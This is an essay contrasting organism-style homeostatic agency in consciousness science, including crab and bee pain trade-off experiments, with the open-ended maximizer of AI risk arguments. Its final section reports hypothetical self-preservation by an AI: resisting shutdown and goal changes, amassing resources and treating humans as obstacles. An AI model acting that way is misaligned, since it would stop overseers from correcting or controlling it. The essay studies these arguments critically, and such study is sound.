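# Organisms with Many Needs and Open-Ended Maximizers: Two Models of Agency in Consciousness Science and AI Risk

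## Two models of an agent

An agent, in the broadest sense, is something that pursues goals. Researchers in two fields have built theories on that idea, but they picture agents very differently. Consciousness scientists ask which beings can feel, and several start from the living organism, which has many needs and must weigh them against one another. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask how a powerful machine could do harm, and their classic arguments start from a system that pursues a single objective as far as it can.

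An animal is hungry and thirsty on a cold morning. It eats until it is full and then stops, although there is food left. It walks to a stream, drinks, and looks for a patch of sun. If a predator appears during the meal, the animal drops the food and runs, even if it is still hungry. Its behavior at any moment depends on its surroundings and the state of its body.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described an imaginary superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. More paperclips are always better by this goal, so the job is never finished. The example is deliberately silly. According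 to the entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips are useful here because nobody is likely to give a machine this goal, and because it carries none of the emotional load of, say, curing cancer.

Food is a satiable goal for the animal, meaning that the animal can meet it fully, after which more food has no value or does harm. Paperclips are an open-ended goal for the machine, meaning that more is always better. Both terms describe the goal, not how hard or cleverly the agent pursues it. A starving animal may take enormous risks to meet a satiable goal. Bostrom noted that people are unlike his machine. He wrote of our "complicated evolved mental ecology of state-dependent competing drives" and thought that we might have no top goal at all.

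### Homeostasis and the organism model

The picture of the organism comes from physiology. Homeostasis means keeping internal quantities, such as temperature or blood sugar, within a range that the system needs. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) traces the idea to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote in 1878 that a constant internal environment is the condition of a free and independent life. He used "internal environment" to mean mainly the blood plasma and lymph that bathe the tissues. An animal that can keep these fluids steady can stay active as conditions outside its body change.

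The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 and defined it at length in 1929. He took the prefix from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" to allow for some variation. His main illustration was blood sugar, which normally moves between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above that range the body stores the surplus, partly by turning it into glycogen in the liver and muscles, and below it the body turns glycogen back into sugar. Serious symptoms appear only when the level falls to about 45, and the body loses sugar through the kidneys only when the level rises above 180.

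The idea of a set point, a target value for a regulated quantity, came later. In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a mechanism detects a gap between the actual value and a target and acts to close it, as a thermostat does. In 1965 the physiologist H. T. Hammel proposed an equation for body temperature in which the corrective response is proportional to the gap between the measured temperature and the set point. Bechtel and Bich argue that this version of homeostasis, which most textbooks now teach, is narrower than Cannon's. Bodies change their targets, as in fever or hibernation, and prepare for disturbances before they arrive. Some physiologists doubt that any part of the brain holds a target value for temperature.

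"Set point" is therefore a convenient simplification, and whether an agent regulates to a range or to an exact value makes some difference to a theory of agents. An agent that only needs to stay within a range has nothing to correct while it is there, whereas one that aims at an exact value nearly always has some small error to correct.

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1952) turned homeostasis into a general theory of behaviour. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an organism's "essential variables" within physiological limits. Di Paolo (2006) describes these as physiological variables strongly linked to survival. Shivering is adaptive in this sense, and so is a thirsty antelope's journey across the veldt to find water. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, or may sit too far away and stay cold. An experienced cat sits where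 its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns higher or lower.

Ashby applied the same test to houses and then, part by part, to the car, whose springs and brakes limit the stresses on human bone. He also included the reflexes that save animals from collisions, because these keep mechanical stress below the level that causes injury. Running from a predator does the same, so the model also covers the animal that abandons its meal to flee, letting one variable slip for a while to protect another.

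This account does not require an agent to be biological. Ashby thought of the brain as a mechanism, and in 1948 he built a machine, the homeostat, from four linked Royal Air Force bomb-control units. When disturbed, it changed its own configuration until it was stable again.

What connects a bodily deficit to behaviour is a drive, a motivation that grows with the distance between a regulated quantity and its set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this a mathematical form. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, and the drive, D, as the distance of that point from the set point. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

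reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal regulates only its energy level, with a set point of 100 and a current level of 60. The drive is 40. A meal worth 30 units raises the level to 90 and lowers the drive to 10, so the reward is 30. A second, identical meal raises the level to 120, which is 20 away from the set point. The drive has gone up by 10, so the reward is −10. The second meal is bad for the animal even though the model has no special rule telling it to stop eating. In their full version, Keramati and Gutkin raise the distances to powers, which makes a given meal more rewarding the hungrier the animal is.

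### Utility and the maximizer model

The idea of the paperclip machine comes from economics and decision theory. In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. In the 1870s, economists including Léon Walras treated utility as a quantity that buyers try to maximize within their budgets. Later economists gradually dropped the link with pleasure. A modern utility function only assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

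A maximizer is an agent that picks the available action with the highest expected utility or reward. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips, and it can choose between a guaranteed 8 paperclips and a coin toss for 20 or none. It takes the toss, because the expected value is 10.

Economists usually assume that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. The goal is still not satiable, because each unit adds some utility, and the standard textbook consumer always prefers even a slightly larger bundle of goods.

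Herbert Simon was the best-known critic of this picture within economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) set out to redefine rational behaviour to account for the properties of "the choosing organism", which has limited information and a limited capacity to calculate. A year later he used the verb "to satisfice" for what such organisms do. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected result is good enough. With a threshold of 7 paperclips, it would accept either the certain 8 or the coin toss. Simon's own example was an organism with several needs, looking for a path through its surroundings that would let it satisfy all of them to some specified level. The idea was slow to change economics. As late as 1978, Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that many, perhaps most, of the people studying how decisions are actually made were sociologists, psychologists and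 political scientists.

Satisficing means choosing an action that is good enough, whereas satiability is a property of an agent's goals, and an agent can have either without the other. For example, a satisficer with the open-ended goal of making paperclips might settle for any plan that should yield a million. A maximizer might have the satiable goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees and still keep searching for the plan that holds it closest to that temperature.

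Both traditions draw on reinforcement learning, which psychologists use to explain animal behaviour and engineers use to train machines. Through trial and error, the learner comes to favour actions that bring reward, a signal that scores how well it is doing. The aim is to maximize total reward over time. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that such systems therefore learn to take steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later. In machines, engineers usually decide what earns reward. Keramati and Gutkin observe that the theory had not explained how an animal's brain constructs reward, and they propose that the brain does so from bodily needs.

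### Consciousness, sentience, intelligence and agency

Neither model, as defined so far, includes feeling. A thermostat regulates temperature and presumably feels nothing, and once economists stopped defining utility as pleasure, a maximizer did not have to feel anything either. We have to distinguish four properties to see what we can and cannot infer from each model.

Consciousness is having any experience at all, and we lose it under deep general anaesthesia. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, for whom an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Sentience is narrower. Dung defines it as the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences, such as joy, pain and fear. We can at least imagine a being that is conscious but not sentient, one that sees colours and hears sounds while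 nothing ever feels good or bad to it.

Seth describes intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means. He warns against assuming that consciousness comes with intelligence just because the two go together in humans. As far as he knows, nobody has called AlphaFold conscious, although this program, which predicts protein structures, is rather similar internally to the chatbots that people suspect of having feelings.

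Dung breaks agency into five dimensions: pursuing goals, acting without someone else's prompting, affecting the world directly, planning ahead, and acting for reasons. A system can score high or low on each. A bacterium that avoids noxious substances has a minimal goal, though it seems to be neither intelligent nor sentient. A pocket calculator has no goal, since it doesn't keep seeking out any state. Dung defines all five dimensions without reference to experience, and leaves it to future research whether a full agent could in fact exist without consciousness.

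Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show why a single score would mislead. A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and Dung thinks we can best anticipate how a basic one will behave by treating accurate prediction as its goal. He rated such models low on acting unprompted and on affecting the world, because they waited for a user and produced only text. He made an exception for augmented models, which have since become common. Developers now connect language models to tools and leave them to work through long tasks alone.

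### What each field uses the word "agent" for

Consciousness researchers are interested in agency because it may indicate who can feel, and so whose interests count. Seth and his fellow neuroscientist Antonio Damasio tie feeling to the regulation of a living body, though Seth concedes that his view that life is probably necessary for consciousness is a minority one. Some philosophers hold that a certain kind of agency would give a being moral status (meaning that it matters for its own sake) even if it had no experiences. People who work on AI risk are interested in agency because they want to know whether a system could accumulate resources and escape control. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the system can feel.

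As a result, the two fields look for different features. In Dung's analysis, the ability to reflect on and endorse one's interests might be what makes those interests matter morally, but its relevance to danger is unclear. Acting unprompted and affecting the world directly are clearly relevant to danger, but he gives them no role in moral status. Planning may matter to both. A system could therefore be a strong candidate for moral concern but pose little threat, or the reverse, so we learn little from a finding that a machine "is an agent" unless we know which features the speaker means.

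The organism and the maximizer may not really differ. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes its total reward, counting later rewards for less than earlier ones, behaves exactly like one that minimizes its deviations from the set point, discounted in the same way. The hungry animal on the cold morning may therefore also be a maximizer, with a differently shaped goal.

It is also unclear whether this difference affects how dangerous an agent is. A full stomach removes an animal's reason to look for more food today, but not its reason to hide some for the winter or to drive rivals away from the store.

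It is unclear which of the two models, if either, describes the AI systems that people train. A language model has no body to keep alive and no blood sugar to maintain. Bostrom's argument concerned a machine with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top-level goal, and training a network to predict text does not build such a goal into it.

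## Needs, feelings and trade-offs in the science of consciousness

The organism model explains why an animal stops eating when it is full, but not why hunger feels like anything. A body can correct its blood sugar without the animal noticing. Several consciousness scientists nevertheless think that experience began with this kind of regulation, and that feelings help an animal manage competing needs. If they are right, how a system handles its needs may be a clue to whether it is conscious.

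### Damasio: feelings show how the body is doing

Antonio Damasio begins with organisms that, in his view, feel nothing. A bacterium detects chemicals at its membrane and responds in ways that keep it alive, and plants do something similar. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) call this sensing. They consider it intelligent but argue that an organism without a nervous system cannot represent its own situation, and so does not know that it has sensed anything. Others, including Arthur Reber, have argued that even single cells can be conscious.

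A nervous system lets an animal form maps and images of its own body. According to Damasio and Damasio, this made homeostatic feelings possible, including hunger, thirst, pain, well-being and fainter ones such as the feeling of breathing. They regard these feelings as the first conscious events in evolution. An animal that feels hungry knows that it lacks something and, in a basic way, that it exists and can fare better or worse. If it can also form images of its surroundings, through sight or hearing, it gains a point of view centred on its felt body. Memory, reasoning and language build on this.

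Illness shows how a homeostatic feeling works. An infection upsets the body's balance and the person feels ill. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) points out that the feeling is graded, so a worse infection feels worse, and that it persists until the balance returns. Meanwhile, it motivates the person to do something about the problem. This closely resembles a drive, except that Singer and Damasio also count satiety and well-being as homeostatic feelings, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's model a body at its set point has a drive of zero. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) goes further and includes feelings that arise from social life, such as gratitude and love.

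Singer and Damasio argue that the regulation has to be felt because feelings could not guide behaviour as they do unless the organism were aware of them. This is open to doubt, since bodies correct many disturbances without any feeling. A reviewer of *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, points out that LeDoux describes much the same interactions between organs and brain without mentioning feelings of hunger or thirst. We cannot tell from the physiology alone which of them is right.

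Damasio's other argument is anatomical. Most of the nerve fibres that carry signals from the internal organs have little or no myelin, the sheath that insulates other fibres and speeds up their signals. Around 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with most of these organs, have none. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore affect the fibres directly, and Singer and Damasio think the fibres carry signals that vary by degree as well as all-or-nothing pulses. In their view, the body and the nervous system "comingle" here, and current AI is poorly suited to modelling the process. These observations suggest that sensing one's own body works differently from seeing or hearing, but it is less clear why slow, graded signals should be felt when fast, all-or-nothing ones are not.

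### Seth: predictions that keep the body alive

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth's argument begins with perception and leads to the body. He draws on predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses. If the signals differ from the prediction, the brain uses the difference, called the prediction error, to revise its predictions. On this view, a person who sees a coffee cup is experiencing the brain's current best guess about what is causing the signals from the eyes.

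The brain can remove a prediction error by revising the prediction or by acting. Suppose it predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and the signals from the body indicate 36. Shivering can make the prediction come true, in which case the prediction works as a set point. Seth thinks most predictions about the inside of the body work this way, because they serve mainly to keep the body in a state it can survive, and less to find out exactly what is happening inside it.

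He uses this difference to explain why some experiences are so unlike others. Predictions about the visible world help us find out what is there, so visual experience presents objects arranged in space. Predictions about the body help regulate it, so emotions and moods present things as going well or badly. Philosophers call this good-or-bad quality of an experience its valence.

Seth's last step is to apply the argument to single cells. Each cell maintains itself and renews its own parts, and some neurons appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A computer does not produce itself, and its software can run on other hardware. Seth argues that in a living brain, what the system is made of may not be cleanly separable from what it does. He supports this with the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that anything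 that actively keeps itself in existence does so by minimizing a quantity closely related to prediction error. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute the theory's larger claims.

Seth's argument gives less support to the claim that only living things can be conscious than to the more modest claim that we can only understand human experience if we remember that we are living bodies. He says the modest claim is easier to defend. In his essay for *Noema* magazine, he also admits that he has no conclusive argument for the bolder claim, which is still a minority view, and doubts that anyone has one yet. He does not claim that all living things are conscious, and he leaves open what distinguishes the conscious ones from the rest.

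### Does it matter whose survival is at stake?

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects to Seth that most of the properties he discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive, and we should look for those properties rather than life.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues, a group of nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, set out to derive a checklist for machine consciousness from existing theories. They accept that a system that maintains itself has an extra reason to track its own states, and that this arguably makes some states good or bad for it. But they see no clear reason to treat pursuing one's own survival differently from pursuing a goal in the outside world, which is a problem for Damasio as well.

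Imagine two robots that run the same program. One uses it to keep its own battery charged, and the other uses it to keep a lighthouse lamp supplied with fuel. Both monitor a level and act when it gets low, but only the first is looking after itself. Butlin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a system works to stop an "energy measure" from dropping, although an operator supplies its power whatever it does. This system could be performing the same computations as one whose survival depends on the measure.

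Whether the difference matters depends on whether one accepts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues adopt it as a working hypothesis. If it is true, two systems that perform the same computations must be equally conscious, whether or not either is keeping itself alive. Seth rejects it, so he can say that the two systems differ in consciousness. Studying animals won't easily settle this, because every animal is alive, whatever its brain computes. Machines with needs of their own, which some researchers have proposed building, would at least separate the computations from being alive.

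### Solms: feeling ranks the needs that compete

In the accounts so far, feeling detects that something is wrong. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms proposes a more specific function for it, which is to determine what an animal should deal with first.

Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, does not think that homeostasis alone produces feeling. He says that thermostats are not conscious and that people regulate their blood pressure without feeling it. An automatic response is enough when a situation is predictable. Feeling becomes useful when the situation is new and the animal has to choose, because it needs some way of judging in the moment how much each option is worth.

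Solms proposes that an animal feels a departure from the balanced state as unpleasant and a return towards it as pleasant. The unpleasantness comes in different kinds, such as hunger, thirst and fear, and the kind identifies the need. This saves effort, because the animal can concentrate on one problem without considering the state of its whole body. But "all needs cannot be felt at once", and Solms thinks that which one the animal feels depends on the strength of its other needs and the opportunities in its surroundings. For example, fear replaces hunger when a predator interrupts a meal.

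He locates this process deep in the brain. Regions in the spinal cord, the brainstem and the hypothalamus monitor the body and first make internal adjustments, but these have limits. A dehydrated animal can save water, but eventually it has to drink. Circuits in the midbrain then rank the unmet needs, and the highest-ranked need becomes a feeling that drives the animal to search. A midbrain region called the periaqueductal grey, where the circuits for the various emotions converge, is central to this process.

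Much of the evidence comes from people and animals with damaged brains. Some children are born with almost no cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that many theories regard as the seat of consciousness. They smile, laugh, fuss and cry in situations where these reactions make sense. Other patients report strong emotions when surgeons electrically stimulate deeper regions of the brain. People who have lost the parts of the cortex that rival theories connect with emotion still report feelings. But the children cannot tell us what they feel, if anything, and the patients who report feelings still have most of their cortex. Solms considers the combined evidence overwhelming, though it is also consistent with the view that the deep regions start an emotion and the cortex makes it conscious.

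Solms also concedes that a process without feeling could conceivably rank needs in the same way. He replies that one can move around without legs, yet many animals do walk on legs. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about vertebrates, but his concession means that we cannot infer feeling in another kind of system merely because it ranks its needs.

### Pleasure as a common currency

Needs are hard to rank because they share no unit. There is no obvious way to compare ten hours without food with a three-degree drop in temperature. In 1992 the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure and displeasure provide a common unit. Butlin and colleagues describe this idea as a "common currency", a single scale on which an animal can compare unlike needs. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended a similar view.

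An invented example shows how such a currency would work. An animal can feed on an exposed hillside or in a sheltered hollow where there is less food. Suppose the meal on the hillside is worth 6 units of pleasure and the cold subtracts 4, which leaves 2. The smaller meal in the hollow is worth 3, with nothing to subtract, so the animal goes to the hollow. After a day without food, eating is more pleasant, and the two meals are worth 10 and 5. Subtracting 4 for the cold still leaves 6 for the hillside, so the animal feeds there. Because the values change with the animal's needs, it doesn't need a separate rule for when hunger outweighs cold.

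The argument shows why a common scale would be useful, but not that the scale has to be conscious. Keramati and Gutkin's drive also combines every bodily need into one number, and their equations don't refer to experience. Cabanac's proposal is best understood as a hypothesis about what serves as the common scale in animals like us. Whether comparing everything on one scale makes an animal a maximizer is a mathematical question, separate from whether the animal feels anything.

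### Crabs and bees that weigh one need against another

Researchers cannot measure a crab's pleasure directly, but they can put two of its needs in conflict, vary the strength of each, and record which one prevails. They call the result a motivational trade-off if the animal gives up more of one thing when the other becomes more important. Most of these experiments pair something harmful with something valuable to test whether the animal might feel pain.

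The alternative explanation is nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by specialized nerve cells, which can trigger a withdrawal reflex without any feeling. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews the experiments on crustaceans, many of which Elwood ran with colleagues at Queen's University Belfast.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and almost never leave one unless another is available. They also prefer some kinds of shell to others. In a 2009 experiment, Mirjam Appel and Elwood gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, raising the voltage with each shock. Crabs in a preferred shell, from the flat periwinkle, stayed until the shocks reached 17.7 volts on average, while crabs in a less preferred shell, from a top snail, left at 14.99 volts.

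This could mean that the better shell gave the crab more protection from the current. But Elwood reports in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* that the type of shell made no difference to the voltage at which the crabs first flinched, which counts against that explanation. The crabs seem to have detected the shocks equally well in both kinds of shell, but how much they would put up with before leaving depended on the shell.

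Another experiment added the threat of a predator. The voltage rose by one volt every ten seconds, from 1 to a maximum of 25. In water with no added odour, 95% of the crabs abandoned their shells, compared with 80% in water with the odour of a harmless animal and 41% in water with the odour of a predator. The crabs that did leave in the presence of the predator odour left at about the same voltage as the others. If danger simply raised the shock a crab would tolerate, we would expect those crabs to have left at higher voltages.

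The shocks also affected the crabs' behavior afterward. Appel and Elwood gave some crabs ten weaker shocks of 8 volts, which drove fewer of them out of their shells, and then offered a new shell of the same species to those that had stayed. Compared with unshocked crabs, they approached the new shell sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Appel and Elwood found similar changes even when they waited 24 hours before offering the shell.

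Shore crabs hide from gulls in dark crevices, so light and shelter matter to them. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) tested 60 crabs one at a time in a tank with a lit area and a dark shelter. Each group of ten faced a different combination of light (dim or bright) and shock on entering the shelter (none, 6 volts or 12 volts). Each crab went through 20 two-minute trials.

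On the first trial, 57 of the 60 crabs entered the shelter. By the last five trials, crabs entered less often the stronger the shock was, and more often if the light was bright. Barr and Elwood interpret this as a trade-off between avoiding shock and avoiding light. The result is less clear than those for hermit crabs, however. In dim light, even crabs that had never been shocked used the shelter less over time, possibly because the experimenters picked up every crab at the end of each trial, and being lifted out of a hiding place may be especially stressful. Only six crabs left the shelter after a shock, all of them from the 12-volt groups, and this was too few to tell whether the light affected the decision to leave.

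The bee experiment in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) tested whether animals can make such a choice from memory. Forty-one bumblebees foraged individually among four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. Coloured squares marked which pair was which. All the feeders were at room temperature in the first stage. In the second, the experimenters heated the pair that always held 40% to 55 °C, a harmful temperature.

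When all four feeders held the same rich sugar solution, bees made half of their feeding visits to one pair while it was cool and 30% after it was heated, so they avoided the heat. They avoided it less when the cool feeders held a weaker solution. The strength of the solution in the other pair affected their choices more when the rich feeders were hot than when they were cool, as we would expect if bees trade off heat against sugar. The statistical evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.039, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real effect).

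A bee has to taste an unscented sugar solution to tell how strong it is. But the average number of times a bee landed on a feeder and left without a meal fell from 2.45 on its first foraging trip to 1.09 on its last. If the bees had been sampling every feeder afresh, they would have kept making these landings. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the bees had learned to use the colours or positions of the feeders, and therefore that the trade-off took place in the brain, not only in the nerves that detect heat.

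Vertebrates behave similarly. Barr and Elwood describe an experiment in which chickens were injected in an ankle joint to imitate gout. The birds limped, sat down or stood on one leg, but after 16 hours without food they fed for a long time and showed almost no sign of pain. Hungry goldfish are less likely to react to a shock in a feeding area, and according to *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, fish also weigh avoiding shocks against staying near a companion.

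### What a trade-off can and cannot show

A pure reflex connects a stimulus to a response in a fixed way. If a hermit crab left its shell by reflex, the same shock should drive it out regardless of the quality of the shell or the smell of the water. Both change the outcome, so information about them must reach whatever controls the response. A reflex also ends soon after the stimulus does, so it cannot explain why crabs in the memory experiments were still readier to change shells a day later.

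But "more than a reflex" could describe many mechanisms, some of them simple. Gibbons and colleagues point out that, in mammals, nerve cells descending from the brain can reduce nociception. An animal might therefore have a reflex whose strength depends on hunger or danger, which would be enough to produce some of the simpler trade-offs. They also cite an earlier example of a trade-off in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 nerve cells. Either this worm is a serious candidate for feeling pain or a trade-off alone is rather weak evidence of pain. An engineer could also program a delivery robot to cross hot ground only when its battery is low, and few people would conclude that the robot dislikes heat.

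Gibbons and colleagues say that their result is consistent with a capacity for pain but is not a formal proof. Elwood likewise treats trade-offs as one kind of evidence among several, along with learning to avoid a place and signs of anxiety. For example, crayfish and small crustaceans called amphipods hide more after shocks outside a shelter, and drugs that reduce anxiety in humans weaken this effect. Elwood argues that we should give animals the benefit of the doubt if we suspect that they feel pain. Partly because of such findings, British law now recognizes crabs and their relatives as sentient.

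The same behaviour is weaker evidence in a machine. Crabs and bees have nervous systems that evolved under some of the same pressures as ours, so it is plausible that they solve similar problems in similar ways. Butlin and colleagues warn against behavioural tests of AI systems because developers can train a system to mimic human behaviour even if it works very differently from a human. The warning applies to language models, which researchers have also tested with written choices between points and pain. Butlin and colleagues recommend examining how a system works inside and comparing that with what matters according to theories of consciousness.

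### How competing goals became a consciousness indicator

Butlin and colleagues list fourteen indicators of consciousness, properties that, according to some theory, make a system a better candidate for being conscious. One of them, AE-1, concerns agency and has two parts with separate origins. The first is "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". The second adds that this counts "especially where this involves flexible responsiveness to competing goals".

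They considered agency because many theories of consciousness mention it. One example is the neuroscientist Björn Merker's midbrain theory, which resembles Solms's account. Merker holds that experience arises from a single model of the animal in its surroundings, weighted by its current needs and used to select actions. Some philosophers have argued independently that consciousness requires agency. Others reply that we can conceive of a being that has experiences but cannot act at all.

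To say what agency is, Butlin and colleagues start with a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who count anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. This would include thermostats, so they add three conditions:

- The system's outputs affect the inputs it receives later. An image classifier such as AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, fails here, because the label it gives to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.
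- The system pursues a goal, selecting outputs because they bring the goal closer.
- The system has learned to produce outputs that serve the goal. They take this condition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who used it to distinguish the actions of animals from the responses of plants, which evolved them, and of thermostats, whose designers built them in.

Typical reinforcement learning systems, which maximize total reward, meet all three criteria. Butlin and colleagues call the criteria relatively minimal and say that existing AI systems arguably meet the first part of AE-1. AE-1 therefore does not require an organism's needs or exclude a system that maximizes a single reward.

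The second part comes from work on animal consciousness. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed that an advanced kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, marks the point in evolution at which a lineage became conscious. An animal with this ability can learn about new and compound stimuli, connect events separated in time, build chains of associations, and quickly revise the value it places on things. They also list several hallmarks of consciousness that this kind of learning requires, including a flexible system of values.

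Advocates of the theory distinguish two ways an agent's values can be flexible. The agent can acquire new goals, as when a sound that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in itself. Its values can also change with its needs, as when a second helping loses its appeal because the first was filling.

Butlin and colleagues find the second kind more relevant to consciousness. Even very simple agents can usually do some basic learning of the first kind, so it adds little to the requirement of agency. Responding to changing needs is more demanding. It may require a centralized architecture that brings together information about different needs. The system must also compare the importance of unlike things, which is the role of Cabanac's common currency. If conscious pleasure and displeasure make such comparisons possible, a system that handles competing goals flexibly is a better candidate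 for having these feelings.

They present each step cautiously, writing that flexible goals "may require" a central system and that valence "could constitute" the common currency. The second step looks especially uncertain for machines, because an engineer can give a robot a common currency by subtracting points for overheating from points for finishing a task, and we need not suppose that the robot feels anything. The argument from centralization is more secure, because it concerns how the system is organized, which researchers can examine directly. But it adds to the case for consciousness only if centralized organization is connected with experience, as several of the theories behind the other indicators suggest.

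Butlin and colleagues also considered adding self-maintenance to the checklist but decided against it. To fit their working hypothesis, they would have had to define it by a system's computations alone, regardless of whether the system really keeps itself in existence, and they thought this would go against the spirit of the theories that emphasize life. Damasio's and Seth's accounts therefore have less influence on AE-1 than its mention of competing goals might suggest.

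AE-1 is also meant to be considered together with the other thirteen properties. Butlin and colleagues claim only that a system with more of the fourteen is a better candidate for consciousness. In 2023 they judged that no existing system was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with these properties. Their 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, again presents indicators as a way to inform credences, or degrees of belief, about whether particular AI systems are conscious.

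AE-1 does not distinguish satiable goals from open-ended ones, or goals that concern the agent's own body from other goals. A robot that balances the speed of its deliveries against the risk of collisions could satisfy the clause about competing goals without having anything like hunger. Bostrom's paperclip machine would satisfy the first part if it learned from feedback which actions produce more paperclips.

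## The open-ended maximizer in arguments about AI risk

Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates a more general argument, that a sufficiently capable machine would be dangerous with almost any goal, including one that sounds harmless. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out an early version, which he presented at a conference in March 2008. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed it further, and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has four main steps:

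1. A highly capable artificial agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake.
2. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve for an agent that survives, keeps the same goal and has plenty of resources.
3. A capable agent behaves roughly like a maximizer, so it will pursue these means whenever they raise its expected utility.
4. Humans stand in the way, because they could switch the agent off and because they use resources that it could use.

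Both writers qualified the conclusion. Omohundro described tendencies that would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's book only outlines an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) is the default outcome.

### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

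The first step, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all three and use them only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The thesis is about what is possible, so we need further reason to think that a machine's actual goals would be bad. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with humanlike values. This is less obvious now that developers train language models on so much human writing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked if it would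 give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The reply shows that the model could recognize what people would object to, but it's weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do, since a system can describe a value without acting on it.

Gallow has a related doubt. If we train a system for a particular task, it seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have any of the countless other goals a mind could have. He sets this doubt aside to test the rest of the argument, and treats the machine's goals as a random draw.

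### Why survival and resources help with most goals

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many chess games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. It could win more with extra computing power and money for chess tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. If someone tries to make it care about checkers too, it has a reason to resist, because it would then play less chess.

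Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but unlike an animal's hunger, they don't weaken as they are satisfied. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so helps them avoid trouble whatever else they want. His own term is "instrumental convergence", the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. The five he lists are survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

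His definition combines two claims that Gallow and Thorstad want to separate, that resources are useful to an agent and that the agent will pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop and accumulate resources, because that would delay the milk. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

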